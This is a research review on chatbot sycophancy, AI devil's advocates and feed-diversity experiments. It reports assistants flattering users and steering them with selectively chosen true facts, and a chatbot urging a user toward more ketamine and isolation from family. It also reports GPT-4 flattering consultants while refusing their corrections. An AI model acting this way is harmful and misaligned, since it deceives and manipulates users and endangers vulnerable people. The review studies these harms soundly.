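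If these 56 people assume that the example is a fair sample of the world, they should raise their estimate for A from 60% to 86%. The other 44, who saw a B-type example, should lower theirs to 27%. The average across all 100 is still 60%, so they have learned nothing as a group, but each person is now surer of one explanation. If the assistant keeps supporting each person's first answer, about 60 people end up nearly certain of A and 40 nearly certain of B, regardless of which is true.

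In the number-puzzle experiment by Batista and Griffiths, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their confidence rose by 9.5 points when the AI chose sequences to fit their guess and by 5.4 with the unmodified GPT model. It fell by 20.6 points when the AI contradicted the guess, and by 56.8 when the sequences came from a random list. The random-list group found the rule most often, and they lost so much confidence because the sequences kept refuting their guesses. About 16% of that group never gave a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI confirmed, so the exact gap in confidence is uncertain. The puzzle took about five minutes, and participants had no reason to care about the answer.

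A user who knew about the flattery could allow for it. Chandra and colleagues simulated whether this would be enough to protect her. Their user starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, and the chatbot reports one fact per round for up to 100 rounds. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true claim. If the chatbot can choose between two true facts, there is a 64% chance that at least one supports the false claim, so a user who leans that way mostly hears encouragement. Each fact supporting the false claim multiplies her odds on it by 1.5, and once she has heard 12 more facts for it than against it, she is more than 99% certain of it.

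Simulated users who suspected flattery became certain of the false claim much less often, but still more often than users of an impartial chatbot, unless the flattery was so frequent that they could easily detect it. They also did worse with a chatbot that reported only true facts than with one that made facts up, probably because selective truth is harder to detect. So a warning may help without solving the problem. However, the simulation had no human participants, and its users heard only from the chatbot, whereas real users can also ask other people.

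### Decisions about money, effort and risk

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how talking to an assistant affects people's decisions. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30 assembled by an earlier study. The tasks included sharing $3 with a stranger, dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, and estimating a tax bill. Most involved real payments. Participants read each task and reported which way they were leaning. They then either decided immediately or first chatted for a few minutes, with an ordinary assistant or with one told to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

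The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it agreed with and flattered users in all 30 tasks. If its sycophancy had pushed users further in the direction they already favoured, those leaning towards a high number and those leaning towards a low one would have ended up further apart.

Without a chat, the two groups' decisions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. A chat with the ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the evidence was reasonably strong in only 10. The one task with some sign of a wider gap asked people what they would pay for two bags of coffee. The more sycophantic assistant, for which 77% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, narrowed the gap by only 0.03, which could easily be chance.

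Few experts had expected this narrowing. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, mostly from economics, psychology and computer science, and 82.3% predicted that the assistant would drive the groups apart. The narrowing was somewhat smaller, at 0.13, on the version of the measure that the experts were predicting. The survey asked them about sycophancy first, which may have led some to overestimate its effect.

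Conlon and Schwardmann think that useful information outweighed the flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations after a chat with the ordinary assistant. Users who leaned in opposite directions also converged more when the assistant stated more facts or raised more arguments against their leaning. For example, an assistant can tell someone that her low estimate of a tax bill is sensible but still explain how tax brackets work, and she may then raise her estimate.

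Users may also discount the flattery they expect. If someone is used to hearing six arguments in favour for every four against, she can treat that mix as neutral. If an assistant then gives her eight for every two, she may take the extra support as evidence for her view. This would explain why extra sycophancy had an effect when the ordinary amount seemed to do little harm. It also fits the finding that people who use AI at least weekly converged more than others. But frequent users may differ in other ways, since the researchers did not assign how often people used AI.

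Convergence is not always an improvement, because most of the tasks had no correct answer. A generous person and a thrifty one may both be right to send a stranger different amounts. Participants had also first seen each problem only minutes earlier and had little pride in their initial leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects on decisions tied to a person's identity, such as those about politics or conflicts between groups.

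### Why the results differ

Compared with people who did not chat, the more sycophantic assistant in Conlon and Schwardmann's study looks roughly harmless and the ordinary one looks helpful. If they had compared only the two assistants, they would have reported that sycophancy drives people apart by 0.18 standard deviations.

| | Agreeable assistant | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to endorse the user, about as strongly as commercial products do | An assistant told to condemn the user | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
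| Ibrahim and colleagues | Told to agree | A neutral assistant | Slightly less satisfied with social contact |
| Rathje and colleagues | Told to validate | A control group | Slightly more extreme and more certain |
| Rathje and colleagues | Ordinary | A control group | No significant change in extremity |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Told to build the user's confidence | No AI | No clear change in decisions |
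| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary | No AI | Decisions closer together |

The right comparison depends on the proposed rule. Someone who wants to keep people away from chatbots altogether has to show that users do worse with chatbots than without AI, and the evidence on economic decisions counts against that. A ban on flattery would replace a flattering assistant with a plainer one. It could be worthwhile even if people do better with the flattering assistant than without AI, as long as they do better still with the plainer one.

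There is little direct evidence on that replacement. In the second experiment of *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback. People with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, and those with the unmodified model added 9, but the final emails scored no better in the study's automated grading. The task may have been too easy to show a difference. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, people converged more in tasks where the assistant was less sycophantic. This gives some reason to expect that an even less sycophantic assistant would help more, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not test one.

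Exaggerated flattery explains some of the remaining conflict, but not all of it. Rathje and colleagues found that a chatbot made political attitudes more extreme only when they had told it to validate people. In the number puzzle, however, the unmodified model did as badly as one set up to confirm every guess.

The subject of the conversation probably matters too. An assistant helping with a tax bill has information the user lacks, and some of it will contradict her even if the assistant tends to agree with her. When she describes a quarrel with a friend, she supplies all the facts. The assistant can add only the friend's likely point of view, and Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention it. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other tasks, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But their moral tasks concerned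 small sums, strangers and public programmes, and nobody had to admit treating a friend badly.

Attitudes are also easier to change than choices. A person can tell a researcher that she feels more in the right and still apologise the next day because she misses her friend. The letters in the study by Cheng and colleagues are some evidence that agreeable assistants also affect what people write, at least in an imagined dispute. A study that followed real quarrels for a month, with comparison groups using a neutral assistant or no AI, would provide better evidence than another survey taken straight after a conversation.

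### Deaths and lawsuits

Ethical experiments avoid putting people at serious risk, so evidence about the gravest harms comes from individual cases. In February 2026, Chandra and colleagues cited press reports that the Human Line Project, which collects such accounts, had documented almost 300 cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs. They also cited November 2025 reporting that linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits against AI companies.

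These reports include the case of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He survived. His chat transcripts show that he eventually suspected the chatbot of flattering him but carried on anyway. Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a mathematical discovery, did the same.

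Reports linking 14 deaths to chatbots do not establish what caused those deaths or how many people chatbots have harmed. ChatGPT alone has about a billion weekly users, and at the world's average suicide rate, roughly 90,000 people in a group that size would die by suicide in a year. Some will have confided in a chatbot beforehand, and distress may lead to long conversations as well as result from them. The true number harmed could be lower than 14, or higher if families never see the conversations. A transcript in which a chatbot urges someone towards danger is stronger evidence than any such count, but it does not show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

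A ruling that lets a lawsuit proceed does not confirm its allegations. At that stage a judge normally asks whether the claims, if true, would justify a trial. Most of the claims in Megan Garcia's suit passed that test, but the case settled, so no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death. The suit that eight states brought against OpenAI in October 2026 also consists of allegations. Even a verdict against a company might not be about sycophancy, since a chatbot can fail a suicidal user in other ways, such as by not directing him to help.

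These cases are consistent with the experiments that found little or no average harm. If a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, an experiment with 1,364 people would most likely include no one who was harmed. At the same rate, it would harm 100,000 of a billion users. Chandra and colleagues quote a similar calculation by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". A regulator may reasonably act against a rare and terrible harm before anyone has proved how often it happens, but the average effects on apologies or political opinions are not evidence of its frequency.

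### What users prefer

People prefer a sycophantic assistant to one that opposes them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who got sycophantic answers trusted the model 6 to 9% more than those whose model condemned or criticised them, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Rathje and colleagues found the same preference in conversations about politics.

In the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of users chose the sycophantic assistant over a neutral one and a challenging one. The test statistic implies that the other two drew about 25% and 20%. People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Similar proportions of each group cited useful advice, so perceived usefulness does not explain why most users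 chose the sycophantic assistant.

Beyond a certain point, more flattery doesn't win more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, users rated the two versions told to be sycophantic no higher than the unmodified model, which averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust. The objective assistant averaged 3.76 and 3.73. The study doesn't show whether users disliked the objective assistant's disagreement or its manner, because the instructions changed both. If they disliked its manner, a company could change it and keep the accuracy while losing little approval.

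Conlon and Schwardmann found that additional sycophancy slightly reduced demand. Users rated the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, from a base of about 65%, but this difference was only marginally significant. For help with a practical decision, a better model attracts people more than a more flattering one does. Users were more than five percentage points more likely to want the newer GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

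### Whether the market fails

Economists say a market fails when competition leaves people worse off than they could be. This can happen because buyers cannot judge what they are buying, or because some of the harm falls on someone else. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to correct sycophancy, since users reward it. Conlon and Schwardmann find little sign that the market is making the problem worse.

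The two positions are compatible, because one is about how sycophantic assistants are and the other is about how that is changing. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their tasks to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no clear trend after 2024. Companies do not seem to be competing to flatter people more, but more than two years of competition had not made any of the tested models balanced by this measure. The tests covered only the first reply to questions about economic decisions.

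Whether that level is too high depends first on whether users notice it. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the sycophantic assistant "objective" and "fair" about as often as others called the critical one that. In the politics experiments, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone who mistakes agreement for an independent assessment cannot reward a company for honesty, even if she wants honest advice. Conlon and Schwardmann's account, in which experienced users correct for flattery without being told, suggests a smaller problem, at least for practical decisions. But in their theory the correction depends on users expecting the flattery, and it fails for those who underestimate it.

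Some of the harm may also fall on people who never use the assistant. If it talks a user out of apologizing to a friend, the friend loses something too. Because the friend is not the company's customer, competition for the user's approval would not make the company take that loss into account. This is the best argument that the market fails in personal advice, but the size of the harm is unknown because the experiment that found fewer apologies compared flattery with criticism, not with neutral advice.

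The case for a market failure is weak for tax bills, savings and similar decisions, because ordinary assistants left people somewhat more accurate than they were on their own, and users did not ask for more flattery. The case is stronger for personal advice, where users often cannot check whether the assistant was right and other people bear some of the harm. Even there, neutral comparisons suggest that the average effects are small, and the evidence does not show that companies would have to oppose their users to remove these effects.

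## Whether built-in opposition improves decisions

A company can stop its assistant from flattering people without making it oppose them. A law requiring opposition therefore needs another justification, most likely that people decide better after hearing objections. Researchers have tested this idea for decades by telling one member of a group to disagree, and more recently by giving that job to language models.

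### People told to disagree

Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis pooled the results of earlier studies on devil's advocates in decision-making. As De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people without one. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, report a similar benefit for groups, compared with groups that received expert advice without criticism. They report a benefit for dialectical inquiry too, in which the critic attacks the first plan and also proposes a rival one. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to finish their plans.

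These studies suggest that an assigned critic is better than no critic. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether an assigned critic is as good as a sincere one. She describes her first experiment in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). People sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much money an injured person should get for pain and suffering. All of them favoured a low award. The messages they saw from the others were scripted. In one version, a group member argued for a high award because she believed in it. In another, she made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate.

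Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter generally had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of further reasons for the low award.

A second experiment, in Nemeth, Brown and Rogers's *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), tested whether it would help if the devil's advocate believed what she was saying. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed solutions. An accomplice typed the same objections in every group. She was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with her own arguments, and one known to agree with them. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. Asking her to play devil's advocate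 removed the benefit, even when everybody knew that she believed her arguments.

Nemeth's explanation is that nobody can change the mind of someone who is playing a part. Listeners also have less reason to doubt themselves, because they know that objecting is part of the role. They can treat the arguments as an exercise in rebuttal, and each rebuttal gives them another reason to keep their first opinion.

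*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a study of 201 employees and managers who worked in groups of three. People tend to look for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement within the group reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

Schwenk and Nemeth reached different conclusions partly because they asked different questions. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions, but a group with more ideas may still choose a bad one. Schwenk's comparison is also closer to a regulator's problem, because someone alone with an assistant usually has no sincere opponent, and the alternative to assigned opposition is often no opposition. Sincere dissent also has limits. According to De Dreu and Weingart, the benefits of disagreement fade quickly as conflict intensifies.

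### What kind of dissent a model can supply

A user who knows that a model was instructed to object can dismiss its objections, just as people could dismiss those of Nemeth's role-player. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) hoped that models could avoid this problem by presenting "genuine opposing viewpoints" without exposing any member of the group to resentment. Using a model does remove that social risk, but it doesn't make the objection sincere.

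A tool that disagrees on the merits is closer to a sincere dissenter than to someone playing a role, because the user can change its assessment with a better argument. Nemeth thinks a role-player cannot be persuaded in this way. But people may not treat a machine's honest assessment as they would a colleague's.

An experiment in South Korea gives some reason to doubt that built-in opposition improves decisions. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into 12 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide whether the junior received part of her payment. The researchers gave seniors reasons to prefer safe options and juniors reasons to prefer ambitious ones. Each group made two decisions, such as whom to promote, and during one of them GPT-4o argued against the emerging consensus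 after about every eight messages.

With the AI, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55 out of 7, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Psychological safety (how free people feel to speak up) and workload did not change significantly. The decisions had no correct answer, so the experiment could not show whether the AI improved them.

A larger study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, had 96 people in 24 groups and added a version in which the junior could send the AI private messages. The AI rephrased these and posted them as its own, so the seniors could not tell that the objections came from someone who believed them. Juniors' psychological safety was 3.17 out of 7 with this version, compared with 4.25 without AI. They had expected the AI to get their views heard, and felt worse when the seniors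 ignored those views. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." If that reaction is common, people give a person's sincere objection less weight when they think it came from a machine.

Juniors were again more satisfied when the AI gave ordinary counterarguments, but across the study the final decisions matched the seniors' preference 80% of the time. An employer could use a tool like this to make staff happier with decisions they had not influenced. One junior thought that if the outcome was going to be the same, "it's better to just make the decision without the AI".

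### Opposing a machine and opposing a group

Chiang and colleagues measured accuracy by asking 350 people in 120 groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction, saw one from a program called RiskComp, discussed the case with the group and then voted. The researchers had trained RiskComp without data on Black defendants with relatively few previous offences, so it did badly on those defendants.

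Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one of four versions, all based on GPT-3.5. Each version argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the group's majority, and either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion. Only the version that opposed RiskComp and replied throughout clearly raised accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations. For a decision that is either right or wrong, this is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly one extra correct decision for every two groups judging eight cases each.

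The evidence for even this gain is weak. Its p-value was 0.047, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. With four versions tested, the chance that at least one would pass that threshold by luck is up to 19%. The gain also came mainly from ordinary cases, not from the defendants on whom RiskComp was least reliable. The advocate had RiskComp's predictions but no information about what was missing from RiskComp's training data, so it could not flag which predictions the group should distrust.

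Opposing the majority had no clear effect on accuracy. Chiang and colleagues suggest that the model's arguments were not convincing enough, or that criticizing the group's opinion damaged the group's confidence and made people less willing to talk. A group can also abandon a program's prediction without anyone having to admit a mistake. The result modestly supports the rule for loan officers described earlier, under which a second system would argue against the first system's recommendation rather than against the officer.

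A much larger gain came from a task that groups could solve only by combining what their members knew. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member had some facts that all three could see and some that only she could see, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate.

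In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the conversation. It could summarise the discussion, encourage a quiet member to speak, or propose an alternative if the group was agreeing too quickly. It was not told which candidate was best. All three members chose the best candidate in 32.6% of the groups without AI and 56.5% of the groups with it.

We can't tell how much of this gain came from the devil's advocate, because the same groups also received summaries and encouragement. In addition, a group counted as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with the AI. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from helping groups reach agreement, whereas a devil's advocate usually challenges agreement.

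Still, this tool intervened selectively, unlike one that opposes every opinion. After each new message, GPT-5 rated from 0 to 100 how helpful each kind of intervention would be, and it stayed silent unless one scored above 70. A law requiring constant opposition would not let a tool stay silent in those cases.

### Asking questions instead of objecting

A tool can also challenge its user by asking questions, as Sarkar's "provocateur" would. In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that began as a government unit, compared questions with plain advice. It gave 3,793 British and American adults a series of problems designed to expose common biases. In one, a taxi driver knows that one route to the airport makes drivers late 15% of the time and another 11%. She takes the better route, gets stuck in traffic and has to choose a route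 for her next trip.

Without AI, this bad luck raised the share of people choosing the worse route by 32 percentage points. Among people who had to consult an AI that gave direct advice, it raised the share by only 10 points. An AI that asked questions and would not give answers produced no clear improvement. The same pattern appeared in two other problems:

| | Without AI | Direct advice | Questions only |
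|---|---|---|---|
| Bad luck makes people abandon the better route | 32 points | 10 points | No clear change |
| Money already spent makes people keep a worse meeting room | 29 points | 16 points | No clear change |
| A random number shifts the typical estimate of daily US births | About 24,000 | About 2,000 | No clear change |

Direct advice made a fourth bias worse. People chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the printed magazine. Adding a pointless third option at the higher price reduced the share choosing the cheap subscription by about 10 percentage points without AI and about 30 with direct advice. The AI could identify the third option as a trick to sell the expensive subscription and still recommend that subscription.

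The only clear effect of the questions was to make people's answers to two related moral dilemmas more consistent. Neither kind of AI improved performance on two later problems that people had to solve alone. This counts against Sarkar's hope that a tool that challenges its users will strengthen their judgment, although a few minutes of practice is a very short test.

More than a third of the people assigned to the questioning AI gave up:

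| | Finished the study | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 6 minutes |
| Optional advice | 83% | 7 minutes |
| Compulsory advice | 70% | 10 minutes |
| Compulsory questions | 65% | 10 minutes |

Most of the dropout seems to come from having to use the AI and wait for its replies, since nearly as many people left when advice was compulsory as when questions were. The people who left also differed from those who stayed. BIT calculates that under the worst assumptions about those who left, several of its results could shrink substantially or even reverse.

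Questions may suit open-ended work better. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, 45 design students planned a new website for residents to report problems such as potholes. Some students only reviewed their plans, some followed written steps for thinking about conflicts between the people affected, and the rest received blunt objections that an AI had written from those people's points of view. Students who used the written steps or the AI reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than those who only reviewed their plans. Students with the AI also came up with more ideas and discarded more, but the written steps achieved much of the benefit without the risk of invented objections.

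Nemeth suggests something similar for groups without a sincere dissenter. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she told Schlitz about an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, whose staff decide to buy a stock and then spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong. She thinks this is about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter, because the writers have to think the objections through and answer questions about them. An AI tool could ask for such a memo, but if it also wrote the memo, the staff would no longer have to think the objections through themselves, which is what Nemeth values in the exercise.

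In *Beyond the Recommender*, Liu, Manson and colleagues (2026) propose comparing an AI that recommends a decision to managers with a "Challenger-AI" that questions assumptions and points out weaknesses. They expect the challenger to make managers consider information more thoroughly and decide better, but also to require more mental effort. These are still hypotheses, so they do not yet support a mandate.

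### Disagreement backed by evidence

The evidence is much better for conversations in which an AI contradicts a false belief with facts. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published the best-known experiments in *Science* in 2024. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. On average, belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and it was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

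The researchers had told the model to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, so this was not a pure test of disagreement on the merits. But nearly all the theories were false, so the side they assigned also had better evidence. When participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, their belief in it did not fall.

Later experiments help separate the effect of evidence from the effect of being argued with. In one by the same team, the model lost its effect when told to persuade people without factual evidence. In another, the conversations worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert. This suggests that good evidence can persuade people even when they know it comes from a machine, which is encouraging for AI tools.

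In a 2026 study, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. It raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to promote the theories. If a rule assigned a tool its side, the tool could therefore persuade people of falsehoods as well as truths. Requiring accuracy reduces that danger but does not remove it, since a one-sided selection of true facts can also mislead, as simulations by Chandra and colleagues showed.

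*Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed ten sets of decisions in which the AI was correct 77% of the time, and found that people seldom changed their minds when correct advice contradicted them. Decisions were more accurate when the person and the AI instead judged each case separately and a second person decided the cases on which they disagreed.

The earlier example, in which a user is right 70% of the time and a tool 80% of the time, shows why this can work. Out of 100 questions, they are both right on 56 and disagree on 38. If the user switches to the tool's answer on a random third of the disagreements, she gets about 73 right instead of 70. If a second person who is also right 70% of the time settles all 38, about 27 come out right, for a total of 83, compared with 80 from always following the tool. The calculation assumes that all three make their mistakes independently, and questions that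 are hard for all of them would reduce the gain. For a second person to help in this way, the tool only has to show which cases need another look, without persuading anyone.

### The costs of a tool that argues back

A tool may also produce arguments for its own mistakes. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and examined what happened when the consultants tried to check the model's answers.

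At first, GPT-4 gave more statistics to support its original recommendation. When the consultants pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be thorough, but kept the same conclusion. If they continued, it combined appeals to its credibility, to logic and to their working relationship. The logs show that a tool can flatter users and resist their corrections in the same reply. A regulator who measured honesty by how rarely a model backs down would give this behaviour a good score. The logs do not show what the consultants would have decided with a more candid model.

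The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat and using a second AI to criticise the first one's output. The most successful devil's advocate in the experiment by Chiang and colleagues also challenged the machine's answer.

Persuasion is especially risky when the user is unsure. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) found that AI counterarguments could reverse people's judgments in trolley dilemmas, which ask whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save several. Reversals were more common among people who had little confidence in their judgment or found the dilemma hard. Older adults with lower cognitive functioning may be especially open to such influence, according to the study. Because these dilemmas have no agreed answer, a reversal can't be counted as an improvement. A rule that made every tool argue back would most affect people who doubt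 themselves, whether or not they are right.

People may dislike objections that help them decide. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, members of the most accurate groups gave their own performance the lowest average rating, 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups whose advocate posted three criticisms of RiskComp and then stopped. Members of the most accurate groups also rated their teammates' information as less useful than people without an advocate did. Users of the challenging assistant tested by Ibrahim and colleagues also felt worse after talking to it. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys might remove the version that worked best and keep one like the Korean tool, which pleased people without changing many decisions.

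People in the groups with advocates reported about the same workload as the others, apart from rating their own performance lower. Repetition bothered them more than the extra effort did. Some groups decided to ignore an advocate that kept making the same point, and a senior in the first Korean study said he paid less attention to the AI as the discussion went on.

### When an objection is worth its cost

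A tool built to disagree can lead users to correct a wrong answer or abandon a right one. Suppose 100 people answer a yes-or-no question, 70 of them correctly, and the tool then argues against every answer. If 10% of the people who were right switch, seven correct answers are lost. To make up for that, at least seven of the 30 people who were wrong, or 23%, have to switch too. The tool therefore improves accuracy in this group only if people who were wrong are more than 2.3 times as likely to switch as people who were right.

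In general, if a share p of users is right, assigned opposition helps only when wrong users switch more than p/(1 − p) times as readily as right users. A tool that disagrees on the merits, and is right with probability t, challenges fewer right answers. If its errors are independent of the users', the threshold falls to p(1 − t)/[(1 − p)t]. For a tool that is right 80% of the time:

| Share of users who are right | Assigned opposition helps if wrong users switch more than | Disagreement on the merits helps if wrong users switch more than |
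|---|---|---|
| One-third | 0.5 times as readily | 0.1 times as readily |
| 70% | 2.3 times as readily | 0.6 times as readily |
| 90% | 9 times as readily | 2.3 times as readily |

This helps explain why the task with scattered information was promising for a devil's advocate. Only about a third of those groups succeeded without help, so an objection was more likely to disturb a wrong choice than a right one. (With three candidates, some groups would switch from one wrong choice to another, so the real threshold is higher than the table shows.) The same reasoning suggests why dissent can do harm when the existing advice is good. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people received predictions from a panel of AIs. A single dissenting AI partly relieved the pressure to conform. But on two tasks, one of them predicting reoffending, people who had initially disagreed with the AI ended up more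 accurate when the panel was unanimous.

The same formula applies when a tool opposes a machine's recommendation, with p as the machine's accuracy. RiskComp was right on only about 56% of the cases that the groups discussed, so an advocate against it had to be 1.3 times as effective against wrong predictions as against right ones. Banks would presumably use a more accurate system. If the first system in the loan example were right 90% of the time, a second system assigned to oppose it would have to be nine times as effective against its mistakes as against its correct recommendations. The case for the second system would weaken as the first improved.

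The rule for loan officers therefore needs to change. The second system should assess each application without seeing the first one's answer and object only when it reaches a different conclusion, rather than always arguing against the first. A second officer would then decide the disputed cases, as in *Beyond AI advice*. Staff would also no longer have to read a page of objections to every sound decision. The bank would still need to test the arrangement on its own cases, because most of the experiments on AI advocates used students or online volunteers who had little to lose from a mistake.

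## Whether showing people opposing content changes their views

A diversity rule for feeds would show opposing posts to people who opened the app for something else, whereas a devil's advocate challenges someone who has a decision to make. Supporters of the rule expect it to make people better informed, less extreme or less hostile to those who disagree with them. Since 2017, researchers have tested these expectations by changing what real users of Facebook, X (formerly Twitter) and Reddit see.

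The experiments are relevant to three policies, which a regulator should consider separately. Under a rule requiring more opposing content, a tenant who supports a rent cap would see posts by landlords. Under a rule against hostile content, she would not see posts that call landlords parasites or tenants scroungers. Under a rule against personalisation, she might see the newest posts from the accounts she follows, whatever their content.

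The experiments also measure different things. Some track opinions on policy, some test knowledge of the news, and many measure affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party compared with one's own. To measure it, researchers usually ask people how warmly they feel towards each party, from 0 to 100 degrees, and take the difference.

### More content from the other side

The best-known warning comes from a Twitter experiment, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018). The researchers surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. They offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media organisations and non-profit groups on the other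 political side.

On a seven-point scale of policy opinions, Republicans who got the offer ended the month 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not. Democrats became very slightly more liberal, a change small enough to be due to chance. Bail and colleagues also give a much larger figure, 0.60 points, for Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the posts. But only 53 people did so, and the method in effect attributes the whole group's shift to them.

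The researchers could not establish why Republicans moved away from the views they were reading. The account featured prominent political figures, who tend to be more extreme than ordinary voters. It also increased the total amount of political content people saw, which might have had the same effect without any opposing views.

News outlets produced no such backlash on Facebook. For *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, Levy (2021) recruited 37,494 Americans and invited random groups to follow up to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, or four conservative ones, such as Fox News. About half of each group followed at least one outlet without being paid to. They also visited the outlets' websites, even when the politics did not match their own. Over the next two weeks, the gap in slant between the news sites the two groups visited was 14% of the usual gap between liberals and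 conservatives.

Two months later, 17,635 people answered a second survey. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller among those offered outlets from the other side than among those offered outlets from their own. For people who followed new outlets because of the offer, Levy puts the difference at 0.96 degrees. Opinions on issues and politicians did not measurably change. Comparing these two groups cannot show whether opposing news reduced dislike or like-minded news increased it. A comparison with people who got no offer suggests that the opposing news mattered, but it is less reliable because those people were more likely to complete the second survey.

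The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Bail and colleagues measured opinions, while Levy found an effect on dislike of the other side, and neither found that opinions moved towards that side. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (2022), which compares the two results, notes that Levy used news outlets. A report in an opposing newspaper may provoke people less than a stream of messages from opposing politicians. Levy's participants also knew which outlets they were agreeing to follow.

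The closest test of a diversity mandate was a series of experiments that academics and Meta ran together during the 2020 US election. Meta could not block publication. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the project's independent observer considered the studies rigorous but said the company "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

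*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes one of these experiments, which studied 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook gave a lower rank in half of these users' feeds to everything from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics.

| Source of the posts people saw | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
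| User's own side | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The diversity of these average shares rises from 92% of the maximum to 99% under the entropy formula that a regulator might use. But Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims, and none clearly changed. They could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

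The political content users saw changed little, despite the nearly perfect score. The average user went from seeing about 55 posts a day from the other side to about 71, but only about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw was about politics. If the same was true of the extra 16 posts, a user saw roughly one more political post from the other side each day, compared with the 24 that Bail's account sent out. A regulator that set its target by counting sources could therefore get an almost ideal score without showing people many more opposing arguments.

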